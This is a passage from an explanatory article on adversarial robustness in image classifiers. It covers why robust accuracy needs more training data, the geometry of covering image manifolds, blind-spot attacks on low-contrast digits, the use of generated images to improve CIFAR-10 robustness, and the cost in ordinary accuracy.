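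The absolute figures are too favourable. On clothing pictures, Piat and colleagues report 91% accuracy under PGD for a network with 86% accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under the worst allowed change can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image alone, so the attack must have missed errors. The large gaps between rows are more reliable than the percentages, although a stronger attack could narrow or widen them.

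### Why robustness needs more examples

Adversarial training covers only the neighbourhoods of the training images, so its success on new images may depend on the number of training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness to adversarial examples can require many more training images than ordinary accuracy does.

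They considered two classes whose examples are vectors of d numbers. The classes have centres θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and each example is its class's centre plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every number. The simplest method of classifying a new example multiplies each of its numbers by the corresponding number in a known example of the θ class and adds the products. If the total is positive, the method assigns the new example to the θ class.

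Suppose d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 4. The noise is four times as large as the signal in each number, but it mostly cancels out over the whole vector. For a new example from the θ class, the total is 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 940. One training example is therefore enough for an error rate of about 0.05%.

An attacker who can change each number by 0.5 chooses the harmful direction every time, so the changes add up. When the classifier is trained on one example, the attacker can lower the total by about 5,050 and cause an error on about 98% of new examples. Averaging ten training examples removes much of the noise from the classifier, so the attacker can lower the total by only about 2,010, and the error rate under attack falls to about 0.2%.

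The general result is for noise that grows in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. If ε is the largest change to each number, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

ε² × √d.

By this rule, ImageNet pictures would need about seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 pictures. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples. With too few, any method's expected error rate under attack is close to 50%, the same as guessing.

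Their experiments with real images showed a similar gap. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87% ordinary accuracy on test images but 47% robust accuracy, the best published figure at the time. Its robust accuracy on the training images was about 50 points higher. The network resisted attacks on the images it trained on, but often failed to resist them on new images.

The need for extra data depends on the kind of image. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is 1 or −1, like a pixel that is white or black. Rounding each number to the nearer value removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a similar step to networks for handwritten digits greatly reduced the number of training images they needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs contain many intermediate shades.

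In the first model, extra examples help by averaging out noise. They come from the same two clouds of points as the earlier examples, so the theorem supports collecting more images but doesn't show that those images should fill empty cells.

### How densely images must cover a surface

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make an argument about coverage. They assume that the images of each class lie on a k-dimensional surface in a space with many more dimensions. The safest boundary between classes runs midway between their surfaces. Let r be the shortest distance from a surface to that boundary.

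Their simplified version of adversarial training guarantees the correct label within a distance r of every training image and nothing beyond. An attacker starts from any point on the surface and moves it by at most ε. If every point on the surface is within δ of a training image, the altered image is within δ + ε of one. The label is therefore safe if

δ ≤ r − ε.

A regular grid of training images achieves this spacing. On a flat k-dimensional cube with sides of length s, it needs about

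(√k × s / 2δ)^k

images. For a square with sides of 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 50.

The table repeats the calculation with s = 1 and r = 0.75 at 13 and 26 dimensions, the lowest and highest estimates by Pope and colleagues for CIFAR-10. The last column divides the cube's volume by that of a ball with radius δ, which gives a lower bound for any arrangement.

| Dimensions | Attacker's limit ε | Required δ | Images in the grid | Minimum for any arrangement |
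|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 17 million | 9,000 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 143 billion | 74 million |
| 26 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 144 billion |
| 26 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^18 |

The table shows how quickly the number of photographs needed grows. Halving the spacing multiplies that number by 8,192 at 13 dimensions and by 67 million at 26. Because the side lengths are arbitrary, the table does not predict how many photographs CIFAR-10 needs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class.

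The balls around the training images can cover the whole surface and still miss nearly all of the space just off it, where an attacker can move. If the surface were a 13-dimensional cube with sides of 1 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, balls of radius 0.5 around 50,000 images would fill at most a fraction of about 2 × 10^−17 of the region within 0.5 of the surface. In a later study of dimension, Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial errors to the many directions that lead away from natural images.

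This is a worst case, because real networks don't behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on many test photographs far from every training image. The number of training images needed also depends on the learning method. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image can need far fewer images for the same robustness. In one example with flat surfaces, the number falls by a factor of at least 90 at 13 dimensions and 8,192 at 26.

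*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) introduced a training method in which the attack may move an image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the region closer to that image than to any other training image, instead of within a fixed distance. The method significantly improved on the best previous robustness for handwritten digits and was competitive on CIFAR-10. Engineers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of denser data by making better use of the images they already have.

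### Blind spots in the training data

If sparse training data causes adversarial errors, attacks should succeed more often on test images that are far from the training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this. They ran each image through a network, took the activations h(x) from a late layer, and averaged the distances to the five nearest training images:

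D(x) = (1/5) × Σ ‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖.

They then attacked the test images that an adversarially trained network labelled correctly. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often as D(x) rose. The pattern was the same when the activations came from an ordinary network. For CIFAR-10, it also held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five.

Distance from the training images may not be the cause. An unusual photograph, such as a frog seen from below, could be both far from those images and close to the boundary with another class. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add training images near some of the distant test images, retrain the classifier, and check whether those test images become harder to attack than the other distant ones.

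Zhang and colleagues call an image a blind spot if it is valid, the network labels it correctly, and it lies in a region with little training data where attacks succeed easily. They made such images from handwritten digits by multiplying every pixel value by α and adding β, which lowers the contrast and turns the black background grey. People can still easily read the digits, and the network's accuracy stayed at about 98%.

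Attacks on the original digits could change each pixel by up to 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1. The same change is relatively larger in a low-contrast image, so the table uses a stricter limit of 0.3 × α.

| α | Background before the attack | Lightest background the attack can make | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
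| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The lighter an attack can make the background, the more often it succeeds. This may be because the networks ignore faint pixels, as Schmidt and colleagues suspected many defended digit networks do. A network that ignores values up to about 0.3 is safe when the background starts at 0 and the attacker can add at most 0.3. If the background starts at 0.1, a smaller change can exceed that threshold.

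The training set had a gap, but D(x) barely changed for the digits that fell in it. Zhang and colleagues found the distances of the original and grey digits so similar that they could not reliably tell the two groups apart. A tester whose list of operating conditions included background brightness would have found the gap. Adding grey backgrounds to the training set would probably close it, and Zhang and colleagues accept that such additions can remove some blind spots. But they object that nobody can list every variation of a complex photograph.

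They estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. They give no distance at which a blind spot begins, and their estimate is close to the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack. That share was 46% in their experiment, because the network mislabelled 13% of the images without an attack and attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the rest. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how often adversarial training fails than of how much of the distribution the training set misses.

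### Filling the gaps with unlabelled and generated images

Collecting and labelling millions of new photographs is expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper training images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled images, which they labelled automatically with an existing classifier and then used in adversarial training as if the labels were correct. Gowal and colleagues used generated images in 2021, and Zekai Wang and colleagues used images from newer diffusion models in 2023. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows as researchers scale up this approach.

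Huang, Chen and Lin compare recent results on CIFAR-10 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, which can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
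| 20 million (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million (2025) | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, plus diffusion features (2026) | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

This is a large improvement on the 47% reached in 2018, and ordinary accuracy rose as well. On ImageNet, adding 4 million generated images also raised one network's robust accuracy, from 49.40% to 54.34% with perturbations limited to 4/255.

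The returns diminish quickly. The two rows for WideResNet-28-10 are the fairest comparison, although the network with 20 million images also trained for three times as many passes. Nineteen million extra images came with a gain of 3.35 points, or about 0.8 points per doubling. At that rate, the same network would need roughly 20 billion images to reach 75%. The step from 20 million to 50 million images looks better, but the network was also much larger.

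The generated images may have produced these gains without adding new kinds of picture. The diffusion model learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier, so it can vary and combine what they show but has no other source of information. If every training photograph of a deer were in daylight, the model would be unlikely to generate deer at night. CLIP's web images, by contrast, came from new sources. The generated images were also not aimed at empty cells, so the experiments do not show whether a million images chosen for coverage would work better than a million typical ones.

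Some of the benefit doesn't depend on extra images. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier when its internal activations resemble those of a diffusion model given the same image. Without any generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and ordinary accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. They also question the common view that generated images help mainly because of their high quality, and cite evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones.

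### Wrong labels and the cost in ordinary accuracy

A generated image can do harm in training if it doesn't match its label. If 1% of 50 million images were mislabeled, that would be 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set. People can check only a sample. If they found no wrong labels in 1,000 random images, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 150,000 mislabeled images. The risk is higher with coverage-guided generators because many of their images are invalid.

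More data has not closed the gap with ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's activations after training instead of adding images. In July 2026, Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. The highest robust accuracies were 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255.

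On CIFAR-10 images without an attack, MeanSparse has an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, as the undefended network in Salvatore and colleagues' study did, and the robust one fails on 24.72% of them. If a share a of all images is under attack, the two error rates are equal when

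0.5(1 − a) + 100a = 6.4(1 − a) + 24.72a.

The solution is a = 0.073, so if all errors are equally serious, the robust network is better only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images it receives. A wildlife camera will probably never receive that high a share of altered images, but a filter for banned images might, because people trying to get past it have a reason to alter what they upload.
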